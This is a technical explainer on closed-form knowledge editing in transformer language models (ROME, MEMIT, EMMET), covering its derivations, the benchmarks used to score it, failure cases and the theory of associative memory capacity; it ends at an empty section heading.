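# What linear key-value edits to language models can and cannot guarantee

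## How a layer of a language model can be read as a store of keys and values

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained language model by altering some of its weights, the numbers set by training, without training the model again. For example, an edit might make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. One family of methods calculates the change with a formula, and the result is called a closed-form edit. The formula treats a single weight matrix as a memory in which an input vector is used to look up an output vector. It corrects the matrix so that looking up the vector for "Eiffel Tower" gives an output that leads to "Rome". On a small model, this takes about two seconds.

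The formula comes with a proof about the matrix, but people who use the edited model care about the text it produces. They care whether a reworded question also gets the new answer, whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris, and whether somebody who wants the old answer can still get it. How much the proof guarantees about the text depends on which vectors enter the matrix and on what a linear memory returns for a vector near a stored one.

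### Inside one layer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the hidden state, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the hidden state. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, so that the state at "Tower" can reflect the "Eiffel" before it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the result for layer l as

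h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the hidden state, a the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward part. Later layers work on the running sum, and the last state at the last position determines the next token.

The feed-forward part consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is a rescaled copy of the hidden state. The first matrix maps x to a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second maps that vector back to the original number of entries. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that matrices like these make up two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

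Let the key k be the vector that leaves σ and enters the second matrix, W_out, and let the value v be the vector that comes out. If we write W for W_out, then v = Wk, which is linear in k. The names make sense because k depends on the text (the current token plus whatever attention has brought in), and v is what the layer adds to the running sum in response. W is the same for every token.

### A matrix as a memory

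A linear associative memory is a matrix W treated as a store of key-value pairs, where Wk is approximately v for each stored key k and its value v. The oldest way to build one is to multiply each value by the transpose of its key and add the results: W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … .

In a two-dimensional example, the key for the Eiffel Tower is k₁ = (1, 0) with value v₁ = (3, 1), and the key for the Colosseum is k₂ = (0, 1) with value v₂ = (0, 2). The sum of products is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by k₁ gives (3, 1), and multiplying it by k₂ gives (0, 2). Both lookups are exact because the keys are orthogonal. Their dot product is zero, so neither pair contributes to the result when the matrix is multiplied by the other pair's key.

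If the Colosseum's key is changed to k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1, but its dot product with k₁ is now 0.6. The same recipe then gives the rows (3, 0) and (2.2, 1.6), and looking up k₁ returns (3, 2.2). This is v₁ plus 0.6 times v₂, so the result for the Eiffel Tower includes part of the Colosseum's value. In general, when every key has length 1, looking up a stored key returns its value plus unwanted crosstalk, which is the sum of all the other stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the key being looked up.

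Instead of adding products, we can choose W to minimize the total squared error over all stored pairs. In the example, this gives W the rows (3, −2.25) and (1, 1.75), which return both values exactly for the stored keys even though the keys overlap. Exact recall is guaranteed whenever no stored key is a linear combination of the others, which is possible only if there are no more pairs than entries in a key.

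The repair does not help with a key that nobody stored. Looking up (0.8, 0.6) in the repaired matrix gives (1.05, 1.85), which equals 0.35 times v₁ plus 0.75 times v₂. A linear memory has no "not found" result, so every key gets a blend of the stored values, and the blend changes smoothly as the key changes.

Real keys overlap a good deal. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, σ sets negative numbers to zero, so two keys can be orthogonal only if they share no active entries. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer. Even at 10%, two keys with randomly placed active entries would share about 40 of them.

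### From 1972 to language models

The idea is more than fifty years old. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) proposed the sum of products as a general model of associative memory and already used the terms "key vector" and "crosstalk". He also showed that an incomplete key can retrieve a whole pattern. In a simulation, he connected 4,000 memory elements at random to a grid of 140 inputs, stored two patterns on top of each other, and recovered most of each from a key that resembled it. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) reached much the same construction from neuroscience, with one group of neurons projecting to another. Presenting a stored pattern to the first group produces its partner in the second, plus noise from all the other associations. Anderson calculated the average size of that noise.

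Both authors valued the tolerance for imperfect keys. Editing a language model also depends on it, since a paraphrase rarely produces exactly the key that the editor used. But the same tolerance lets an edit affect other subjects whose keys are similar.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) turned the old theory into a tool for editing image generators. They treated one layer of a trained generator as a least-squares memory that already held many key-value pairs, and derived how to overwrite one pair while disturbing the rest as little as possible. After one such change, the generator drew trees growing out of church towers in every new image where it would have drawn a tower top.

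Training doesn't explicitly write key-value pairs into these matrices. It adjusts them by gradient descent, in many small steps that each reduce the model's error. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) reviews a theorem that partly justifies calling the result a memory. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same outputs as its starting matrix plus a linear key-value memory, in which the keys are the inputs seen during training and the values are the error signals at each step. The stored items are therefore corrections from training, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one separate entry per fact.

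Geva and colleagues were the first to read language model layers as keys and values, but they used the word "key" differently. For them, a key is a fixed row of the first matrix that detects a pattern in the input, and the corresponding row of the second matrix is its value. They sampled 160 keys and had graduate students inspect the 25 training passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as passages ending in "substitutes" or passages about television shows. However, a single key seldom determines a layer's output. In at least 68% of cases, the output's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token for any individual value in that layer.

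Closed-form editing relies on an interpretation by Meng and colleagues, who treated the whole vector entering the second matrix as the key, and the matrix as a linear associative memory in the sense of Kohonen and Anderson. On this reading, a layer receives a new key at every token rather than having 4,096 fixed keys. From here on, "key" means this input vector.

They also had evidence about which layer and token to edit. They added noise to the input vectors for the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored one internal state at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position,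 the feed-forward parts mattered much more than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). This is why they make the edit for the Eiffel Tower at "Tower". The paper also shows exceptions to these averages. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### What an edit is for and how researchers score it

The practical reason to edit a model is to keep its facts current. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that models give obsolete answers unless someone updates them, and that retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not serve this purpose, but it makes a good test. No factual training text contains the claim, so if the model produces it, the edit is the cause.

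Meng and colleagues made this edit in two ways. Changing a late attention layer altered the model's response to only one sentence. The model placed the tower in Rome when given the wording used for the edit, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described a symbol of France and the revolution in Paris. Changing a middle feed-forward matrix with their formula, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), came much closer to changing a fact. After that edit, the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with St. Peter's Basilica.

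Three scores measure that difference. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is success on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the share of other facts for which the model keeps its old answer, such as that the Louvre is in Paris.

Most published results come from two test sets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, to test edits. Each record contains a false statement to insert into the model, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow instead of Ankara. It also has two paraphrases and a set of "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, such as other institutions based in Ankara. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The older set, zsRE, has questions with true answers. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge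 Editing Collapse* (2026) describes its paraphrases as back-translations (into another language and back again) and its specificity test as unrelated questions. Scoring on zsRE checks, token by token, whether the right answer is the model's top choice.

Unrelated questions turn out to be a weak test of damage. Retraining one layer on the new statement until the model produces it, a crude method called fine-tuning, lowered zsRE specificity on GPT-2 XL only from 24.2% to 23.2%. CounterFact's neighbors exposed the harm:

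| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Both sets are still standard in 2026, although *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) adds WikiBigEdit, a stream of more than 500,000 questions drawn from real changes to Wikidata.

CounterFact's criterion is lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than one named alternative, and the model might still write something else. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared four editors on GPT-J under this criterion and a stricter one, which requires each token of the new answer to be the model's top choice. MEMIT, the successor to ROME that writes many facts at once, scored highest of the four under CounterFact's criterion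 (0.866) and lowest under the stricter one (0.312).

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a second way that evaluations overstate editing success. Many of them feed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while testing the later ones, and stop the output at the correct length. When models answered realistic questions without this help, the average success of six editing methods fell from about 96% to 38.5%. That average slightly understates the success of closed-form edits, since it includes one method that scored 1.2%; ROME scored 58.5%.

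No scoring rule can settle which other facts should change after an edit. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, ask whether a model edited to give Michael Jordan's 1998 most-valuable-player award to Reggie Miller should also place Miller on the Chicago Bulls. There is no settled answer, so "unchanged answers on other facts" always means unchanged on a list of facts that somebody chose.

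### Three kinds of guarantee

A claim that an edit works can cover one listed input, inputs drawn at random from some distribution, or every input an adversary could choose. Papers on editing contain claims of the first two kinds, which readers easily mistake for the third.

ROME's formula guarantees that the new matrix returns exactly the desired value for one listed input, the key k* at which the edit is written. This guarantee follows from the algebra and does not depend on a test set. Meng and colleagues compute k* by averaging the keys that the subject produces after a number of short random texts, so the exact guarantee may hold only at a vector that no actual sentence produces.

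Distributional guarantees concern averages and frequencies. Anderson's noise calculation is one, since it averages over random sets of stored patterns. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for keys whose coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution. ROME also limits disturbance to other facts on average, over keys collected from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. The 96.4% in the table is a related empirical estimate for paraphrases built from CounterFact's templates, and it may not hold for questions from other sources.

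An adversarial guarantee would have to hold for the worst input in a stated set, and its strength depends on that set, which could be all vectors near k*, all keys that some text can produce, or all prompts below a certain length. A high average success rate is a poor substitute. If an edit gives the new answer on 99% of rewordings, someone who tries independent random rewordings has an even chance of seeing the old answer within 69 attempts, and someone who deliberately searches for failures may need far fewer. That failure rate is tolerable when the edit corrects an outdated headquarters address, but not when it is meant to remove instructions for making a weapon.

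## The closed-form edit and its effect on every input

Infinitely many matrices map the edit key to the desired value. ROME's formula gives the one that disturbs the old key-value pairs least on average, which also determines how the edit affects every other key.

### Deriving the ROME update

Suppose that the matrix W already stores a large number n of pairs. Write their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀, and their values as the columns of V₀. Meng and colleagues start from the assumption that training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero shows what such a fit must satisfy:

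W K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the same pairs as well as it can while returning the desired value v* at the edit key k*. In symbols, the problem is to

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

where ‖…‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimizing under an equality condition, bring in one unknown vector Λ and give

ŴK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

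Subtracting the equation for W from the equation for Ŵ removes V₀:

(Ŵ − W)K₀K₀ᵀ = Λk*ᵀ

Now let C be the second-moment matrix, which is K₀K₀ᵀ divided by n, or the average of k times its transpose. Multiplying by its inverse, and letting Λ absorb the factor n, leaves

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk* = v* then fixes the last unknown:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The method is usable only because V₀ drops out of the formula, since nobody knows which key-value pairs the model stored during training. C is easy to estimate by running ordinary text through the model and recording the key at every token, including tokens outside names. The estimate is invertible if the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so 100,000 sampled tokens are plenty.

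The assumption that W is a perfect least-squares fit looks doubtful, but the result doesn't depend on it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) gets the same formula by minimizing ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖², the squared change in the layer's outputs, whatever those outputs were before. In the version for random inputs in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), ordinary keys follow a normal distribution with second-moment matrix C, and ROME's update adds the least total variance to the layer's output among all updates that return v* at k*. The normal distribution isn't essential, because the average squared change in the output depends on the distribution of keys only through C. But ROME's update minimizes only this average, so the output can still change a lot at a few particular keys.

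### Where the edit key and the desired value come from

The derivation takes k* and v* as given. For k*, Meng and colleagues average the keys at the last token of the subject's name over several short random prefixes generated by the model. The main text of the paper mentions 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while the implementation appendix mentions 20 (ten of length 5 and ten of length 10). The exact choice of prefixes seems to matter little. On GPT-2 XL, the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity was 89.2 with prefixes and 86.1 without any, and using longer prefixes or more of them hardly changed the score.

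Since attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, nothing after the subject's name can affect this key. The key at "Tower" is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is in" as in "The Eiffel Tower was built by". The edit therefore changes what the layer adds at "Tower" whatever the question is, so v* has to change one answer about the tower without making the others wrong.

No formula gives such a vector, so the editor searches for it. With the model's weights fixed, it replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. The loss has two main terms. The first is the negative logarithm of the new answer's probability, averaged over prompts that begin with the random prefixes. The second penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that it still predicts that the Eiffel Tower is a tower.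 The search stops early if the total loss falls to 0.05, which means the geometric mean of the new answer's probability across the prompts is at least 95%.

The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that credited Microsoft with creating the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this kind of side effect essence drift. It is a failure of v*, and the closed form covers only the last step, writing v* into the matrix. The claim that v* leads to "Rome" is an empirical result from a few dozen prompts.

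In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied the same method to a newer kind of model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Later words can influence the key in these models, so Park and Jo compute both k* and v* with masked slots already in place for the answer. They found that the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, was still the best place to edit.

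### One correction, scaled by the overlap

Let the correction r be the desired value minus the old value at the edit key, r = v* − Wk*. Let the match vector be

u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

ROME's update is then simply Ŵ = W + ruᵀ. (Meng and colleagues write u for C⁻¹k* alone and put the denominator into Λ, but the product is the same.) Multiplying the new matrix by an arbitrary key k gives

Ŵk = Wk + (u·k)r

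This equation describes the edit's entire direct effect on the layer. At every token position of every input, the layer returns its old output plus p times one fixed vector, where p = u·k is the overlap. At the edit key k*, p = u·k* = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = 1, so the output is exactly v*.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* while studying how repeated edits affect other facts, and they interpreted it geometrically. Whitening a key means multiplying it by C to the power minus one half, which rescales keys so that they vary equally in all directions. The overlap is the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the whitened edit key. It is zero exactly when the whitened keys are perpendicular.

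A two-dimensional example shows how much difference this makes. Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, so ordinary keys have a typical size of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Let the edit key be k* = (10, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.1, 1), its dot product with k* is 2, and the match vector is u = (0.05, 0.5).

| Key | Whitened key | Overlap | Overlap if the formula ignored C |
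|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (10, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |

The three keys point within 12 degrees of each other, so an edit computed without C would give all three nearly the full correction. Including C gives less weight to a first coordinate of 10, because most keys have a first coordinate of about that size. The small second coordinate then does as much to identify the subject as the large first one.

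By the same algebra, the average disturbance to ordinary keys, measured as mean squared overlap, is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). This is one half in the example, which is high because the example's keys have only two entries. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the keys that went into C equals the number of entries in a key. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so an edit key of average whitened length would have a typical overlap of about 1/80 with other keys. Overlaps measured in real models cluster around zero, but with a long tail of larger ones.

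### What a graded effect means

The overlap changes smoothly with the key. The formula has no condition that limits the edit to inputs about the Eiffel Tower, and no cutoff distance from k*. A key with overlap 0.5 receives half the correction, one with overlap −0.3 receives 0.3 times the correction in the opposite direction, and a longer key such as (20, 2) receives twice the correction.

The edit leaves the output for a key k unchanged only when u·k = 0. In two dimensions, the keys that meet this condition form a line through the origin. In a real layer they form a hyperplane, a subspace with one dimension fewer than the space of keys. A key from real text has practically no chance of lying exactly on it. ROME makes overlaps small on average but doesn't set any particular one to zero. The null-space method tries to set them to zero for a sample of preserved keys.

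The edit also applies the full correction to keys other than the edit key. In the example, (0, 2) has an overlap of 1 and gets the whole correction, although it is almost perpendicular to (10, 1). The algebra determines the output at k*, but every key with overlap 1 gets the same correction.

Ŵ is W plus ruᵀ, so the edit offsets the old association rather than erasing it. At k*, the offset is exact and the output no longer contains the old value. At other keys, the offset is only partial. We can split any key into p times k* plus a remainder on which the edit has no effect. For example, (10, 0) is half of (10, 1) plus (5, −0.5). For this key, the edited matrix returns half of v* plus whatever the old matrix returned for (5, −0.5). If that remainder carries information about Paris, the information still reaches the output.

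*TANSAR* (2026) points out that a memory built as a plain sum of products can lose an association exactly, by subtraction of that association's term, but that weights trained by gradient descent lack this property. They contain no separate term for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so an editor can only add a change that counteracts the association. Someone else may then be able to undo that change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports restoring a model's original outputs with high accuracy from the edited weights alone, without any details of the edit.

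With no correction the model prefers "Paris", and with the full correction it prefers "Rome", so its answer must change at some point as the correction increases. The required overlap, p_min, is the smallest overlap at which the model prefers the new answer. The key (10, 0) in the example has an overlap of 0.5, so the model would answer "Rome" if p_min were 0.4. If p_min were 0.6, it would answer "Paris", even though the edit had worked exactly as designed.

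*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) states the requirement as a lower bound on the whitened similarity between the edit key and the key of any input with the same meaning. Specificity requires an upper bound for neighboring subjects such as the Louvre, whose key must stay below the overlap at which its own answer would flip. The formula for u uses only k* and the average statistics in C, so whether an edit meets both requirements depends on where the keys of rewordings and neighboring subjects happen to fall.

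### When the prompt misses the edit key

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that ROME's released code did not implement the published formula. The mismatch provided an accidental test of the difference between exactness at k* and success on a prompt. The code used the averaged key k* in some places and k°, the key of the prompt without any prefix, in others. It computed the correction as v* − Wk° and divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k°, which makes the overlap equal 1 at k° instead of k*.

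This does no harm when k° and k* are similar. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that wrecked the whole model, against 9.60 for normal edits. Dividing by a number 240 times smaller makes every overlap count 240 times as much, so one edit adds a much larger multiple of r to the output for nearly every input. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the subjects of these edits were single-token names at the start of the prompt, where these models produce unusual keys.

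Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but the corrected edit succeeded on only 5% of the same difficult cases in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2 7B. Success on normal cases typically exceeds 90%. The edited matrix still returned v* at k*, but the test prompt produced a key far from k*, so little of the correction applied to it. When Yang and colleagues put one of the editor's random prefixes in front of the prompt, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91%.

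For ordinary subjects, the averaged key and the bare key are close enough that choosing between them is a trade-off. Gupta and colleagues compared them in 5,000 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, using each consistently. The averaged key is approximately right across many contexts rather than exact at the literal prompt. This was worthwhile, because it lowered efficacy only slightly (99.0% against 99.7%) and improved generalization much more (95.8% against 88.7%).

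### Many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time, and on GPT-J, performance began to degrade by 32 successive edits. To write a whole batch in one calculation, MEMIT drops the equality condition and adds the new pairs to the old ones in the sum of squared errors.

Let K₁ hold the edit keys as columns and V₁ the desired values. The best fit to old and new pairs together is a matrix W + Δ that satisfies

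(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, as before, gives

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ

The matrix R = V₁ − WK₁ has one correction per column. Nobody has the full list of old keys, so MEMIT replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with a weighted second-moment matrix, C₀ = λC. The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The number λ acts as the assumed count of old pairs, each weighted the same as a new pair. Meng and colleagues set it to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

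Now apply this to a batch of one. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a single product of two vectors, yields

k*ᵀ(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*

Since k*ᵀC₀⁻¹ equals s times uᵀ, the update becomes

Δ = (s/(1 + s)) ruᵀ

A single MEMIT edit in one layer is therefore a ROME edit at reduced strength. The match vector is the same, but the edit key receives only s/(1 + s) of the correction, and a key with overlap p receives p times that. This fraction is below 1 for any finite λ above zero, so recall is never exact. In the two-dimensional example with λ = 1, s is 2, and the three keys receive two-thirds, one-third and none of the correction. With λ = 10, s falls to 0.2 and the edit key receives only a sixth.

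*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) proves this rule and measures how much its effect varies between requests. Across 500 sampled edits, the quantity that plays the role of s was about 49 times larger at the 95th percentile than at the 5th on zsRE, and four to five times larger on CounterFact. Earlier edits can lower this quantity further, because their keys are added to the ones to protect. The usual search for v* does not account for this shrinkage, so it may choose a value that the matrix will only partly produce. *MetaKE* includes the expected shrinkage in the search.

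A single layer of GPT-J would deliver just over half the correction for a key of average whitened length, because keys have 16,384 entries and s is therefore about 16,384/15,000, or 1.1. MEMIT makes up part of the shortfall by editing six layers in sequence. At each layer, it measures how much of the intended change is still missing at the last of the six and assigns the current layer an equal share of it. If every layer delivered half its share, and later layers passed the additions on unchanged, the total would be about 77% of the correction. That can be enough, because the new answer only has to reach p_min, which may not take the full correction.

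The choice of λ therefore determines how much exactness to give up. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, specificity and fluency improved, efficacy and generalization fell, and the combined score peaked near λ = 10,000. They also found that ROME generalizes better than MEMIT when there are only a few edits, and thought the equality condition was probably the reason. The shrinkage rule may explain how, since scaling every overlap down pushes borderline paraphrases below p_min. Gupta and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by confining both to one layer, and their results give this idea mixed support. ROME's generalization was 96.7% and MEMIT's 91.7% on Llama 2 7B, but the difference was at most 0.2 points on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

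### Keeping the equality for a batch

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli also asked what happens if a batch keeps ROME's condition, so that every new pair must hold exactly. Their method, EMMET, minimizes the disturbance to K₀ subject to ŴK₁ = V₁. The derivation is the one for ROME with a separate multiplier for each edit, and the result is

Δ = RD⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹, where D = K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁

With one edit, D is the number s and the formula reduces to ROME. With several, each edit gets its own match vector, which has overlap 1 with that edit's key and 0 with every other key in the batch. Such vectors exist only if no edit key is a linear combination of the others.

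MEMIT's update can take almost the same form:

Δ = R(D + I)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The added I is the whole difference between a penalty and an equality. To see what it does, keep the edit at (10, 1) in the example, with correction r₁, and add a second edit at (10, 0), with correction r₂. The key (10, −1) belongs to a third subject that nobody wants to change.

| Key | Added by EMMET | Added by MEMIT with λ = 1 |
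|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), first edit | r₁ | 0.6r₁ + 0.2r₂ |
| (10, 0), second edit | r₂ | 0.2r₁ + 0.4r₂ |
| (10, −1), bystander | −r₁ + 2r₂ | −0.2r₁ + 0.6r₂ |

EMMET makes both edits exactly, but it disturbs the third subject. To separate two keys that lie close together, the match vectors must change steeply between them, and they keep changing at the same rate beyond the keys. As a result, the third subject, which the first edit alone would not have affected, receives minus one times one correction plus twice the other. MEMIT mixes the two edits and applies neither in full, but it disturbs the third subject far less.

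With real batches, D is often so close to having no inverse that small rounding errors become large errors in the update. Gupta and colleagues stabilize the calculation by adding 0.1 times the identity matrix to D before inverting it. The update then no longer satisfies the equality that defines EMMET, and its formula is algebraically identical to MEMIT with λ lowered to 0.1.

That identity probably explains some of their results. EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000 edits. They also did similar damage to Llama 2 7B on four general language tasks, although Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would do less. When they varied the weight on preserving old keys, both methods reached the same peak, but EMMET needed a larger weight. Under a true equality constraint, that weight would cancel out of EMMET's formula and have no effect.

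Another explanation, from Gupta and colleagues, is that the averaged key only approximates the key of any real prompt, so fitting it exactly gains little. The failures on single-token names support this too, and the two explanations are compatible.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice between equality and penalty a matter of degree by putting one adjustable weight on the new pairs and another on the old ones. As the weight on the new pairs grows without limit, the solution approaches ROME for a single edit and EMMET for a batch. For a single edit, a weight w changes the delivered fraction from s/(1 + s) to ws/(1 + ws), which approaches 1 as w grows. The match vector stays the same, so a heavier weight brings the output at k* closer to v* and strengthens the effect on every other key in the same proportion.

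## Crosstalk and capacity: how many associations one matrix can hold

Each pair stored in a matrix adds crosstalk to the lookup of every other pair, which limits how many pairs the matrix can hold. The limit depends on what counts as correct recall. The strictest criterion requires the matrix to return the exact value. A weaker one requires only that the right answer score higher than every other answer, and a still weaker one requires only that it be among the top scorers. ROME's equality condition requires the exact value, while researchers test edited models by how answers rank.

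### Recalling the exact value

A matrix whose keys have d entries can store at most d arbitrary pairs exactly, because the keys must be linearly independent. If one stored key were the sum of two others, the matrix would return the sum of their values for it, whatever value the editor wanted.

Kohonen's sum of products does worse, because it returns exact values only for orthogonal keys. Two random keys of length 1 have a dot product of about 1/√d, so with n stored pairs the crosstalk is about √(n/d) times as long as a value. A better choice of keys hardly helps. The squared dot products among n vectors of length 1, including each vector's product with itself, always add up to at least n²/d. After subtracting the n products of vectors with themselves, this leaves an average of at least n/d − 1 per key. *TANSAR* states the result as a limit on the number of pairs:

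n ≤ d(1 + ε²)

where ε² is the mean squared crosstalk relative to the squared length of a value. Even if we tolerate crosstalk as large as the value itself, a sum of products holds only 2d pairs.

### Ranking the right answer first

A language model chooses its next token by comparing scores, so the right answer can still score highest when the matrix returns a badly distorted value. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) showed in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that capacity rises from the order of d to the order of d², the number of weights in the matrix, when the output only has to pick the right item from a fixed list. They proved that a sum of products recalls all n pairs if d² is larger than n times some power of log n.

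Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact threshold. In their setting, pair i has a key kᵢ and an answer vector tᵢ, each with d entries that are independent draws from a normal distribution. The score of answer j for key i is tⱼᵀWkᵢ, and the matrix recalls pair i if tᵢ outscores all n − 1 competitors. The threshold is

d² = 2n log n

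with the natural logarithm. If d² exceeds this by any fixed percentage, the probability that some matrix recalls every pair tends to 1 as d and n grow. If d² falls short by any fixed percentage, that probability tends to 0. The theorem covers every possible matrix, including one chosen with full knowledge of the pairs, so a cleverer storage rule cannot get past the threshold.

The logarithm comes from the number of competitors. Suppose keys and answers have length about 1, and the matrix stores the pairs as a sum of outer products. When we look up kᵢ, the pair's own term gives the right answer a score of about 1. Every other stored pair adds a product of two random dot products to each score. Each dot product is about 1/√d in size, so each pair contributes about 1/d. The n contributions have random signs, so their sum is about √n/d in size. The right answer has to beat every competitor, and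 the highest of n independent normal variables is about √(2 log n) times the typical size. The right answer therefore wins if 1 > √(2n log n)/d, or d² > 2n log n.

For d = 4,096, the threshold is roughly 630,000 pairs. At that load, the crosstalk in a sum of products is 12 times as long as the value, but it spreads over 4,096 dimensions, so its component along any one answer is typically about 0.19. The highest score among the 630,000 wrong answers is about 5.2 times that, or 1.0, which equals the right answer's score.

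This argument covers a typical key, but a sum of products fails on some of the others. Crosstalk also affects the right answer's score, lowering it by about √(2n log n)/d for the worst-affected of n keys. That loss and the highest competitor's gain must together be less than the gap of 1, so the condition becomes d² > 8n log n. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the constant 8 is sufficient for Kohonen's sum of products. This stricter condition lowers the capacity for d = 4,096 to about 174,000 associations.

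A repair procedure closes the gap between 8 and 2. It reserves a small share of the coordinates and stores every pair as a sum of products in the rest. It then finds the few keys whose right answer does not score clearly above the others, and adds a weighted correction for each one in the reserved coordinates. The entries there are independent of the errors being repaired, so the corrections interfere little with other keys. A model editor also repairs an existing memory by adding products, but a trained model has no reserved coordinates, so the editor has to write each correction across the coordinates that all the other keys use.

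Barnfield and colleagues prove that no matrix works below the threshold by treating each comparison between a right answer and a competitor as a linear condition on W. They show that, with too many pairs, some combination of these conditions with positive weights cancels to zero. A matrix that met every condition would make that combination positive, so no such matrix exists.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently reached the same threshold in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics. They studied a simplified problem in which each key has its own separate list of competitors, and its simulation results were indistinguishable from those of the original problem. They also found that a sum of products gives right answers widely varying scores, some far higher than necessary, while the best matrix lifts nearly all of them just above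 the highest competitor. A memory filled close to its limit therefore has little margin on nearly every answer, and a modest amount of new crosstalk could make many answers wrong at once.

### Accepting a shortlist

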